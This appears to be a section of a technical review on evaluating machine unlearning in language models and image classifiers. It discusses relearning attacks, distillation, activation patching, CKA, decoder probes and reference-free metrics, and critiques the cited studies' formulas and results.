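### Benign fine-tuning in language models

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning an unlearned language model on harmless text could bring back the forgotten content. After training on public medical articles, one model produced harmful knowledge about biological weapons. After training on general encyclopedia text about the Harry Potter books, another reproduced memorized passages word for word.

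The second result is more persuasive because an encyclopedia entry doesn't contain the wording of a novel, while medical articles might teach a model some of the biology it is supposed to lack. Hu and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods only suppress a model's outputs.

Comparing with a model that never saw the forget set answers the question better, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) include one in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB to unlearn ten of them. They tested whether the model could give a forgotten author's full name from details such as a birthplace and a date of birth. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either questions about the forgotten authors that differed from the test questions, or questions phrased like the test questions that asked for the names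 of authors in the retain set.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, similarly phrased questions about entirely different people brought forgotten names back within a few updates, while questions about the forgotten authors themselves brought back none. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest but was also the most vulnerable, and the names recovered fully.

Yoon and colleagues gave the same two treatments to a model fine-tuned on only the other 190 authors, and it produced none of the forgotten names at any checkpoint, up to 47 steps. The control is demanding for the first set because many of its questions mention the forgotten authors by name. The names that returned in the unlearned models must therefore have come from information that unlearning had not removed.

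Their explanation is that unlearning mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers. During unlearning, the model's error grew faster on the stock words of an answer ("The full name of the author is") than on the name itself. Training on similar questions restores the phrasing, and the model then gives the name. In the unlearned models, the similarly phrased questions also had activations and gradients closer to those of the test questions. This fits the single-update result, in which learning from one example affects another in proportion to the dot product of their activations, though here the training changed more than the last layer.

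The explanation also led to a remedy, which was to have GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in varied forms before unlearning. With these questions, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set rose from 0.10 to 0.41, because forgetting took fewer steps and did less damage.

Models that learned the material in pretraining can also retain different amounts of it after unlearning, even when they seem to have forgotten it equally. Xiao and colleagues compared checkpoints from two unlearning methods with nearly identical accuracy on the forget set and similar error on ordinary text. On both datasets they tested, the version that also used their low-variance technique recovered less of the forgotten knowledge after the same relearning attack.

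Image classifiers seem to behave like the TOFU models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of unlearning in databases of facts, cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored accuracy on the forget set for most unlearned classifiers but not for retrained ones. This is consistent with the zero scores that Dolgova's group got from new heads, because fine-tuning can revive what an existing head learned about the forgotten images, whereas a new head has nothing to revive. The earlier work proposes a criterion called tamper resistance, which requires that the unlearned model do no better on the forget set than the retrained one after the same fine-tuning. Testing this doesn't require comparing activations.

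### When the outputs match almost perfectly

Most of these unlearned models produced different outputs from a retrained model, so one could argue that a closer match would have solved the problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a model directly on the outputs of a model that had never seen the data.

In their first setting, the original model had 100 million weights and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the forget set, so the retrained model trained only on the English. In the second setting, the retain set was addition and subtraction, and the forget set was multiplication and division. They then used distillation, training the original model (the student) to copy the retrained model's outputs (the teacher's) until the two models' output probabilities were almost the same on both retained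 and forgotten material. A second student started from random weights and was trained the same way on the same outputs.

All three models now behaved alike. The researchers trained each one on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared their fastest recoveries. The student that started as the original model relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the retrained model did, while the student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the retrained model.

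The two students had the same teacher and training objective and differed only in their starting weights, so the first student's head start must have come from what the original model had learned. Matching the teacher's outputs almost perfectly did not remove it. The first student's match was approximate, so traces could in principle remain in its outputs, but the random student's match was approximate too. The models were small, and the forget set was half of the language model's training data, far more than a real deletion request would cover.

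Lee and colleagues turned this into an unlearning method. They first suppress a capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the result into a new model with random weights. The new model learns to behave like the suppressed model but never receives its weights, so it gains little of that model's ability to relearn the capability. It relearned much more slowly than the suppressed model, in some cases almost as slowly as a retrained model. The result depends on the suppressed model, and distillation helped less when that model came from RMU. The RMU model had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 6.8% on multiplication and division. The figures were 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

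Distilling into a new model costs about as much as training one, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Higher values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, while using 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model, it made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original pretraining corpus.

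### What remains of the objection

The objection is right that unlearning doesn't have to copy one particular retrained model's activations. The student that started from random weights never had access to those activations, and it still resisted relearning as the retrained model did. Retrained models also differ from one another, and nobody considers that a failure to forget.

If an unlearned model gave the same outputs as a retrained one for every possible input, and its weights never changed again or left the company's servers, the differences inside it would have no effect on anyone. But tests can only sample those inputs, and the weights change or leave the servers when a company releases them, offers fine-tuning or handles further deletion requests.

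Matching outputs are too weak a standard if a model may be trained further. Unlearned image classifiers and language models that passed output tests responded to further training differently from models that had never seen the data. The defensible standard is that an unlearned model responds to further training as another model retrained without the data would.

Whether that requires similar activations is less certain. Dolgova and colleagues link feature mismatch to later behaviour in image classifiers with a new head on a frozen encoder. Lee and colleagues did not measure activations, so the random student may have activations like the retrained model's, or quite different ones that resist relearning equally well. Computing CKA between each of the two students and several retrained models, separately on English and Korean text, would show which is the case.

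## Does resembling the retrained model mean that the knowledge is gone?

The most direct test so far suggests that a high CKA with the retrained model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In their activation-patching study, Lee and colleagues scored 60 fine-tuned language models, half of which had trained on the forget set, by their CKA with a retain-only fine-tuned model. The scores of the two halves overlapped heavily. The study's new metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, separated the two halves almost perfectly. It measures how much of a particular fact the original model can still recover from the unlearned model's activations.

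### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

The score requires the original model, a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, and the unlearned model. For each question about the forget set, Lee and colleagues split the correct answer into a stock opening and a fact. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", the fact is the name. They score only the fact, because a model can predict the stock opening without knowing anything about the author.

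The researchers give every model the same text, the question followed by the correct answer, and look at the positions just before each token of the fact.

First, they run the original model and record *s*ₜ, the log-probability it gives to the *t*-th of the fact's T tokens. Then they run it again, but at one layer ℓ they overwrite its activations at those positions with the retain-only model's. The layers above carry on as usual. The average drop in log-probability is

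$$\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t-s^{\text{ret}}_{t,\ell}\right),$$

where the second term is the log-probability after the replacement. A large drop means that the original model's activations at that layer carry something about the fact that the retain-only model's activations lack. The researchers keep only the layers where the drop is above 0.05. For the 16-layer Llama 1B, this left about 11 layers per question on average. Six of the 400 questions had no such layer, so they dropped out.

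The next step repeats the replacement with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a second drop for each layer. If unlearning removed the fact, this drop should be about as large as the first. If the fact is still there, it should be close to zero. The ratio of the two, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the layer's erasure ratio:

$$E_\ell=\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_{\ell}}{\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}}\right\}\right\}.$$

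Finally, the score for the question is a weighted average over the set K of remaining layers, and the model's score is the average over questions:

$$\text{depth score}=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}\,E_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_{\ell}}.$$

The weights cancel the denominators of the ratios, so the score is the total drop that the unlearned model's activations cause, divided by the total drop that the retain-only model's activations cause. Each layer's contribution is capped at that layer's baseline.

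The earliest layers usually fall below the 0.05 threshold. The replacement changes activations only at the positions just before the fact's tokens, so the rest of the text, including the question, keeps the original model's activations. Later layers can presumably retrieve the fact again from those activations.

The check on models trained without a known share of the forget set gives these scores for three sizes of Llama model.

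| Share of the forget set left out | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All (the reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores aren't exactly proportional to the share left out. At the smallest size, if the tenth of the questions left out of training scored 1, the other nine-tenths averaged about 0.06, even though the model had trained on them. At the largest size, the model that hadn't trained on half of the forget set averaged at most 0.91 on that half.

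The cap at 1 is a likely reason for the second discrepancy. Two models that never trained on a fact still differ a little, so their ratios will scatter around 1. The cap lowers values above 1 to 1 and leaves those below unchanged, which pulls the average down. A perfect unlearning method would therefore probably score somewhat less than 1.

### One fact, two readings

The logit lens is a way to look for a fact inside a model that takes less compute. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector, and an output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that output layer to the running vector at an earlier layer, skipping the later layers. To get an erasure score, Lee and colleagues applied the original model's output layer to all three models, measured how much less probable the fact was than in the original, and combined the layers as before.

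The two methods can disagree completely about the same fact. One unlearned model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers. The table shows its results for an invented author's genre, historical fiction, at every other layer.

| Layer | Patching, drop with retain-only model | Patching, drop with unlearned model | Erasure ratio | Logit lens, drop with retain-only model | Logit lens, drop with unlearned model | Erasure ratio |
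|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The patching column for these five layers adds up to 0.862 out of 4.249, or 0.20, and the score over all layers is 0.209. At layer 13, the retain-only model's activations cut the probability of each token of the fact to about 27% of its original value, while the unlearned model's activations cut it only to about 74%.

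The logit lens gave the same fact an erasure score of 0.801. At layer 13, however, the unlearned model's drop was more than 2.5 times that of a model that had never trained on the fact, which forgetting alone wouldn't cause. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the activations so that a fixed output layer no longer decodes them correctly, though the original model's remaining layers still can. At layer 15, the last layer, no layers remain to do this, and the two methods give identical results.

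The unlearned model's activations must have contributed something that the retain-only model's didn't. The original model's upper layers might already contain the fact and supply it themselves, but the same layers processed the retain-only model's activations, which still caused large drops. Some of the unlearned model's contribution could be general similarity to the original model, from which it was made. The 0.06 in the check on partly exposed models suggests that this effect is small on average.

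### Sixty models with a known history

To compare measures of unlearning, researchers need models that they already know have or lack the knowledge. For *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 60 copies of Llama 1B on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Thirty copies learned the facts in the forget set, as questions and answers, as paraphrased answers or as biographies. The other thirty trained on the retain set, either alone, with wrong answers to the forget-set questions, or with biographies of real celebrities. The team trained each of these six versions at five learning rates and for two lengths of time.

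Lee and colleagues tested 20 measures on these models. They first tested how well each measure separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. The result is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the measure gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to a randomly chosen model without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The other two tests check whether a measure stays stable after a model's weights are compressed to four bits, or after the model is trained on the forget set for one epoch. Both tests use a separate collection of 150 models from eight unlearning methods. The researchers include only models that kept at least 80% of their general ability and that the measure classified as unlearned. The table shows seven of the 20 measures.

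| Measure | AUC on the 60 models | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
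| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Extraction strength, truth ratio and ROUGE depend only on the model's outputs. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can reproduce word for word when given the beginning. Truth ratio compares the probabilities the model assigns to a correct and an incorrect answer. ROUGE measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

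Pairing each model in one group with each model in the other gives 900 pairs. The depth score ordered about 874 of them correctly, the logit lens 834 and CKA 583. With only 30 models per group, the standard error for CKA is about 0.07 as a fraction of the pairs, so its result is only about two standard errors better than guessing. The gap between the depth score and the logit lens is also small compared with their standard errors, which are roughly 0.02 and 0.04.

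### What the result says about CKA

Lee and colleagues explain CKA's poor result by noting that unlearning can change the geometry of activations without removing knowledge. That is true, but it can't explain this result, because nobody had used an unlearning method on any of the 60 models. They differed only in their fine-tuning data, learning rate and length of training, and these ordinary differences must have moved the activations enough to hide the effect of knowing or not knowing 400 answers.

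Some of the overlap comes from the design of the test. Ten of the models without the knowledge had learned wrong answers about the forgotten authors. These models lack the true facts, but there is no reason for their activations to resemble those of a model that never read about the authors. A low CKA with the reference would correctly measure this lack of resemblance, but it counts as a mistake here because the test is about whether a model has the knowledge.

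The formula also makes CKA look worse than it might be. At each layer, let *c* be the original model's CKA with the retain-only model, and *u* the tested model's CKA with it. After the layer weights cancel, the erasure score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell}\max(u_\ell-c_\ell,\,0)}{\sum_{\ell}(1-c_\ell)}.$$

This score is the share of the gap that the tested model closes, calculated as if a perfect match had a CKA of 1, but two retain-only models would have a CKA below 1 with each other. Any model further from the reference than the original model gets a score of exactly zero.

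As a hypothetical example, suppose the original model has a CKA of 0.97 with the reference. A model that never saw the forget set but trained at a higher learning rate might have a CKA of 0.95 and a score of 0. A model that learned the facts at the reference's learning rate might have a CKA of 0.98 and a score of 0.33. The model that learned the facts would then look more thoroughly unlearned than the one that never saw them. The formula allows such reversals whenever training settings affect CKA more than learning the facts does.

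The 0.013 for stability under relearning needs similar care. If relearning changes the score of an unlearned model by *a* and the score of the retain-only model by *b*, the stability is

$$1-\frac{|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}.$$

Stability is 1 when the scores of the unlearned and retain-only models change equally, and 0 when they move in opposite directions or only one of them moves. A value of 0.013 for a single model would mean that the scores moved in opposite directions or that one changed about 150 times as much as the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that even brief fine-tuning shifts the overall geometry, but the low value could also arise because scores can't fall below zero. The retain-only model starts with a perfect score because it is compared with itself, so training can only lower it. An unlearned model that starts at zero may stay there. That would produce almost no stability under relearning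 and almost perfect stability under compression, as the study reports for CKA. This explanation requires the cutoff for counting a model as unlearned to have been close to zero, which is possible when the two groups overlap so much.

So this CKA score, measured against one reference model, can't show whether a small language model has learned a few hundred facts. Comparing with several retain-only models, or using test questions that differ only in the fact, might improve it. Kim and colleagues' ImageNet results are still useful, because removing a hundred classes changes the activations far more. But the experiment shows the same problem as the worked example with the novelists and footballers, in which deleting a fact barely changed CKA.

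### What the depth score finds in unlearned models

A cutoff of 0.77 on the depth score separated the 60 models most accurately, and Lee and colleagues suggest using it as a threshold for calling a model unlearned. The next table gives the depth score for the best version of each method. They chose the best versions using a combination of forgetting, privacy and general ability, without the depth score. The membership score is 1 when membership inference attacks do equally well on the unlearned model and the retain-only one, and it falls as the results get further apart.

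| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Copy its own predictions, with the correct token made less likely | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | Prefer invented alternative answers | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | Avoid the correct answers (a simpler version of NPO) | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers | 0.686 | 0.757 |
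| RMU | Move activations towards random targets | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | Avoid the correct answers | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | Raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 0.251 | 0.000 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO reach the threshold. UNDIAL has the highest depth score but almost the lowest membership score, so its outputs clearly differ from those of a model that never saw the data. Removing the facts is evidently separate from resembling the retain-only model.

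Settings matter about as much as the choice of method. Adding the depth score to the criteria for choosing a version changed NPO's best learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which raised its depth score by 0.199 and would take it past the threshold.

The score also varies by type of question. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions averaged 0.624, while questions about names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions averaged between 0.025 and 0.049. The 21 yes/no questions accounted for almost half of the total score across all 361 questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes/no fact and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

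A simpler explanation is that the higher score could come from a change in how the model starts its replies. In a yes/no question, the fact is the first word of the answer, so the comparison is made at the end of the prompt, where the reply could begin with "Yes" or "I don't know". For the other questions, the text already includes an opening such as "The author's full name is", and "I don't know" no longer fits. Testing yes/no facts with a stock opening before the answer would distinguish the two explanations.

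### How far to trust the depth score

Capping the score at 1 hides damage. If an unlearned model's activations were pure noise, copying them into the original model would cause a large drop at every layer, and the unlearned model would score 1. Jeon and colleagues' information score for image classifiers falls below zero in such cases, which at least flags them. Lee and colleagues advise checking general ability alongside the depth score, which would catch a broken model but miss one that works normally except when someone mentions a forgotten author. Publishing the uncapped ratios would help detect both kinds of model.

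Copying activations between models also works only if their units correspond. This is a reasonable assumption for TOFU, where all three models come from the same pretrained weights. If the reference came from a different random seed, its activations would be meaningless to the original model's upper layers and would cause large drops whether or not the reference had learned the fact. The depth score therefore can't replace CKA for models retrained from scratch, such as the image classifiers in most of this literature.

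The evidence comes from one benchmark, and mostly from a model with one billion weights. The facts tested are short, and the results may not hold for knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning or for facts learned in pretraining.

The researchers were also testing their own measure, and they changed part of the test. Dorna and colleagues had penalised a measure only when knowledge seemed to return too quickly after relearning. The new formula also does so when knowledge seems to return too slowly. This seems fairer, since compression can lower a ROUGE score by making the model write badly. But truth ratio's relearning score fell from 0.43 in the earlier study to 0.234 in the new one, although the collection of unlearned models also changed. The depth score's lead in separating the 60 models doesn't depend on this formula.

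Rankings of measures can also change with the test bed. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA, a model that takes text and images, and found that truth ratio was the most stable of 13 measures but separated the two groups less well than several others. On TOFU, truth ratio was second best at separating the groups but among the least stable under relearning.

The stability result is some evidence that the depth score tracks something useful. A relearning stability of 0.900 means that the smaller change was roughly 80% of the larger, so models that the depth score classified as unlearned regained the facts internally at much the same rate as the retain-only model. The same calculation gives roughly a ninefold difference for ROUGE. However, the regained knowledge was measured with the depth score itself, so a stronger test would be whether models with high depth scores take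 longer to start giving the right answers again.

### Training a decoder on every layer

Patching needs the original model because its upper layers decode the activations. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained new decoders instead. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce the forget-set answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80% of the forget set and tested each decoder on the other 20%. These decoders write out answers, whereas an ordinary probe chooses between a few labels.

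The experiments covered Llama 1B on TOFU, LLaMA2-7B on news articles from a benchmark called MUSE, and Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP. On TOFU, almost all the methods showed more of the forgotten information in at least some inner layers than in their outputs. On MUSE, decoders for every method recovered article text that the models no longer reproduced. When asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, three unlearned models gave a wrong year, but decoders on layer 28 of the same models gave the right one, 2005.

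RMU had seemed the most effective method on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, with 31.2% accuracy compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. Unlearning can make a model get multiple-choice questions wrong by changing how the model ranks the answer letters at one position, so knowledge may remain elsewhere.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that outputs and activations can come apart in this way. Suppose the activations encode a secret S by their position μ along some direction, with random noise of variance τ² added. Let ε measure how much a move along that direction changes the relative scores of the output tokens. Then

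$$I(S;\text{activations})\ge\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;\text{output})\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu),$$

where I is mutual information and N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread. If N(μ) is three times τ², the activations hold at least one bit about the secret, enough to answer a yes/no question. Setting ε to zero removes all of it from the output and none of it from the activations. This is the earlier toy classifier with its ships in a more general form. The proof shows that such a model can exist, while the decoders are meant to show that unlearning methods actually produce one.

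### What would the decoder recover from a retrained model?

Reisizadeh and colleagues compare unlearned models with the original, but they don't report results from the same decoders on a model that never saw the forget set. Without that control, it's hard to know how much of the recovered information was in the unlearned model and how much the decoder learned in its own training.

The decoder had ample opportunity to learn the answers during its own training. It is as large as the model's output layer, which has more than 250 million weights in Llama 1B. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions on each of 20 authors, so a random split would leave about 16 questions per author for training. Some of the answers overlap, so a decoder that has learned an author's genre from one question might well use it to answer another. The held-out MUSE articles are better evidence because the wording of one article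 can't be worked out from the others, though even a model that never saw them would match some common words.

Controls have changed how other probing results are interpreted. When Yong and colleagues probed SCRUB's encoder for airplanes, the 46% accuracy was no sign of leftover knowledge, because a retrained encoder gave almost the same result. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) trained linear probes to tell passages that a language model had memorized from paraphrases that it hadn't, then tested them on passages left out of the probes' training. It subtracted the accuracy of a probe that separates two unmemorized paraphrases. The remaining advantage was 0.323 for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 0.188 for an untrained copy with random weights.

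Probes can also reach high accuracy by chance when there are few examples and many layers to choose from. Rupa and Andy trained a model to imitate one that had never memorized the passages, and the probe still scored 0.922, which they take as evidence that the traces survived. But on Pythia-70M they use the best accuracy over several layers, and randomly shuffled labels reach 0.929 or more on that measure 5% of the time. A score of 0.922 on that measure would not be significant at the 5% level.

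A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe relied on, the probe's advantage at that layer dropped from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model's recall of the passages hardly changed. Patching is better in this respect because it measures whether the later layers can turn the activations into the answer.

The lack of a retrained model also affects how to interpret PARS, the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose. PARS trains the model against decoders at several layers, so that even a well-trained decoder does badly on the forget set. On MUSE, after relearning, PARS scored 26.8 for reproducing articles word for word, compared with 41.3 for SAM, the most comparable rival method. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning.

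Some of PARS's best results look like over-removal. PARS scored −104.6 on a membership measure where the original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The paper treats lower as better, but a model that had never been trained on text about the authors would be unlikely to assign the text such a low probability. The decoder on the PARS model answered the question about the stag party with "2 Silicon Valley techies". The paper counts this as successful erasure, but a model without the knowledge would more likely guess a year.

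One way to stop a decoder from learning the answers is to train it only on material the model should keep. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with a model of an artificial grammar, fitting a linear probe on sequences that use only the kept rules and testing it on the deleted rules. High accuracy means that the model still represents the deleted rules in the same form as the kept ones. For TOFU, the equivalent would be a decoder trained on the retained authors and tested on the forgotten ones.

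Dorna and colleagues tried something close to this. They decoded layer 11 of their unlearned models with the output layer of a model trained only on the retain set, and recovered very little. That could mean the knowledge was gone and the decoders in the September study had learned most of it themselves. But because the output layer came from a different model, it may have failed to decode the unlearned models' activations, as the logit lens did in the historical-fiction example.

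Running the September decoders on a retain-only model would show which explanation is right. If they recover as much from it as from the unlearned models, the apparent leak comes from the decoders' training. If they recover much less, the difference is knowledge that unlearning left behind. Fitting the decoders to a retain-only model would take about as much computing as fitting them to one more unlearned model, and Dorna and colleagues have already published suitable models for TOFU.

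## What can be measured when no retrained model exists?

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their filtered language models on 550 billion tokens, and these models are small by current standards. To get an exact reference for a large language model, a company would have to repeat a far longer run for every deletion request, because each request defines a new retain set. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, add that such a run needs a corpus that provably excludes the subject, and conclude that no true reference exists for a language model's knowledge. A company that did have the retrained model could deploy it and would not need the unlearned one.

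Several studies therefore replace the retrained model with a reference that is easier to get: the original model, the unlearned model's representations of the retained data, or an invented subject that the model can't have learned about.

### Distance from the original model

Developers always have the original model. Le and colleagues use it in a second version of their Representation Unlearning Score. If c_f is the CKA between the unlearned and original models on forgotten images, and c_r is the same for retained images, the score is

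$$\frac{2\,(1-c_f)\,c_r}{(1-c_f)+c_r}.$$

The measure is high when the activations for forgotten images have moved away from the original model's and those for retained images have stayed close. This assumes that a model that never saw the forgotten class would be far from the original on that class and close to it elsewhere. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 that had to forget one class of CIFAR-10. FCS, like fine-tuning, uses the retain set.

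| Model | CKA with original, forgotten | CKA with original, retained | Score against original | Score against retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| POUR-D | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
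| FCS | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent scores 0.79 against the original model, not far below the retrained model's 0.84. Against the retrained model it scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.42 for doing nothing. It also cut accuracy on the retained classes from 94.5% to 86.7%. The first half of the formula raises the score whenever the forgotten images move, even when damage causes the movement.

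The second half should detect damage, and it probably would on ImageNet, where gradient ascent left the whole encoder far from both the original and the retrained model. Here the representations of retained images still had a CKA of 0.80 with the original model's, which lowers the score only a little, and damage confined to the forgotten class wouldn't lower it at all.

Le and colleagues report that the two versions of the score show a similar trend. Among the six methods that use only the forget set, the two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. Adding fine-tuning and FCS lowers the correlation to about 0.27, because those two methods come closest to the retrained model without moving furthest from the original.

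The formula also has the wrong target, because a perfect score requires a CKA of 0 on the forgotten images, and the retrained model had 0.26. On CIFAR-100, the original and retrained models had a CKA of 0.60 on the forgotten class and 0.78 on the others, so the retrained model would score only 0.53. A method that scrambled the forgotten class until its CKA was 0.10, but matched the retrained model's 0.78 on the others, would score 0.84. The right distance from the original model depends on the data, and finding it requires a retrained model.

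The clearest failure is on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Le and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a classifier head on the tissue classes. For the retrained model, they again trained only the head, so its encoder is the same as the original. Its CKA with the original is 1, and its score is 0. POUR-D got the highest score in this experiment, 0.63, by changing an encoder that had learned nothing from the tissue images.

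A distance near zero can still expose a method that left the encoder alone, provided that the forget set had shaped the encoder.

### Patching without the retain-only model

Lee and colleagues give a fallback version of their activation-patching score that needs only the original and unlearned models. It averages, over all layers and questions, how much patching in the unlearned model's activations lowers the log-probability of the right answer. Unlike the full score, it does not divide by the retain-only model's result.

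In a test on 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with one billion weights, the fallback ranked the models almost exactly as the full score did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.994, where 1 means an identical order. About 145 models stayed within ten places of their rank under the full score.

This close agreement is partly expected. All 150 models came from the same original and answered the same TOFU questions, so the retain-only drops are identical for every model, and leaving them out mainly changes how much each question and layer counts. The correlation also compares two forms of the same measure, so the evidence that patching detects knowledge still comes from the 60 models with a known history.

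The fallback loses the scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example about an invented author's genre, the drops at the last layer were 0.436 with the unlearned model's activations and 1.713 with the retain-only model's, so the method had achieved about a quarter of the full drop. From the first number alone, nobody could tell this partial removal from complete removal of a fact that the original model barely knew. The suggested threshold of 0.77 for calling a model unlearned also no longer applies.

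Without the cap at 1, the fallback score rewards damage to the model even more than the full score does. If a test of general ability rules out broken models, a developer could use the fallback score to choose between two methods for the same model and facts, but this score can't show that the better method has removed enough.

### Comparing forgotten records with their neighbours

When no retrained model exists, the retained data can serve as the reference. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) proposes the measures M2, which needs a retrained model, and M4, which doesn't. M4 can be checked against M2 to see whether it is a good substitute.

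They avoid CKA because it gives one number for a whole set of inputs, while a deletion request usually concerns one person's records. M2 instead takes each record's activations just before the output layer and computes the cosine between the unlearned and retrained models:

$$M_2=\underset{x\in\text{forget}}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos\big(h_u(x),h_r(x)\big)-\underset{x\in\text{retain}}{\mathrm{median}}\cos\big(h_u(x),h_r(x)\big),$$

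where h_u(x) and h_r(x) are the two models' activations for record *x*. A value of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one as well on forgotten records as on retained ones. To make the units correspond, Cosma and Finke start the original and retrained models from the same random seed. Such pairs had an average similarity of 0.993, compared with 0.431 for retrained models from different seeds.

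M4 uses only the unlearned model and the division of the data:

1. For each forgotten record, find the retained record with the most similar activations and note the cosine.
2. Do the same for each retained record, leaving out the record itself.
3. Compute the share of retained records whose closest match is no closer than the forgotten record's.
4. Average this share over the forget set.

If a forgotten record's closest match has a cosine similarity of 0.97, and 80 of 100 retained records have a closest match at or below 0.97, the record scores 0.80. Cosma and Finke expect a properly erased record to look like a typical retained one and score 0.50. They interpret higher values as leftover memorisation and lower values as a sign that the method pushed the record too far away.

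The main experiment used ten datasets of table rows, such as bank customers and heart patients, and a small network with two hidden layers. It applied four methods separately (gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB) to make the network forget a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. All four passed the output tests. On average, a membership inference attack was right between 48.6% and 53.9% of the time, and accuracy held up on the retained data. But M2 was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, significantly so in ten. Bad Teacher, which trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on the forgotten records, gave the same result.

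Cosma and Finke conclude that the output tests certify erasure that is incomplete. But the gaps are small, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and M2 subtracts one group's median from the other group's mean. This can produce a gap even when the forgotten and retained records have identical similarities. If nine in ten similarities in each group were 0.99 and the rest were 0.89, the mean would be 0.98 and the median 0.99, so M2 would be −0.01. The real data also have a tail of low similarities. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both groups, only three of the 12 results stayed significant and five changed sign.

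In a check on pairs of retrained models, the measure's values were centred near zero. But those pairs had different seeds and much lower similarities, so the check doesn't show that the tail is harmless in the main experiment.

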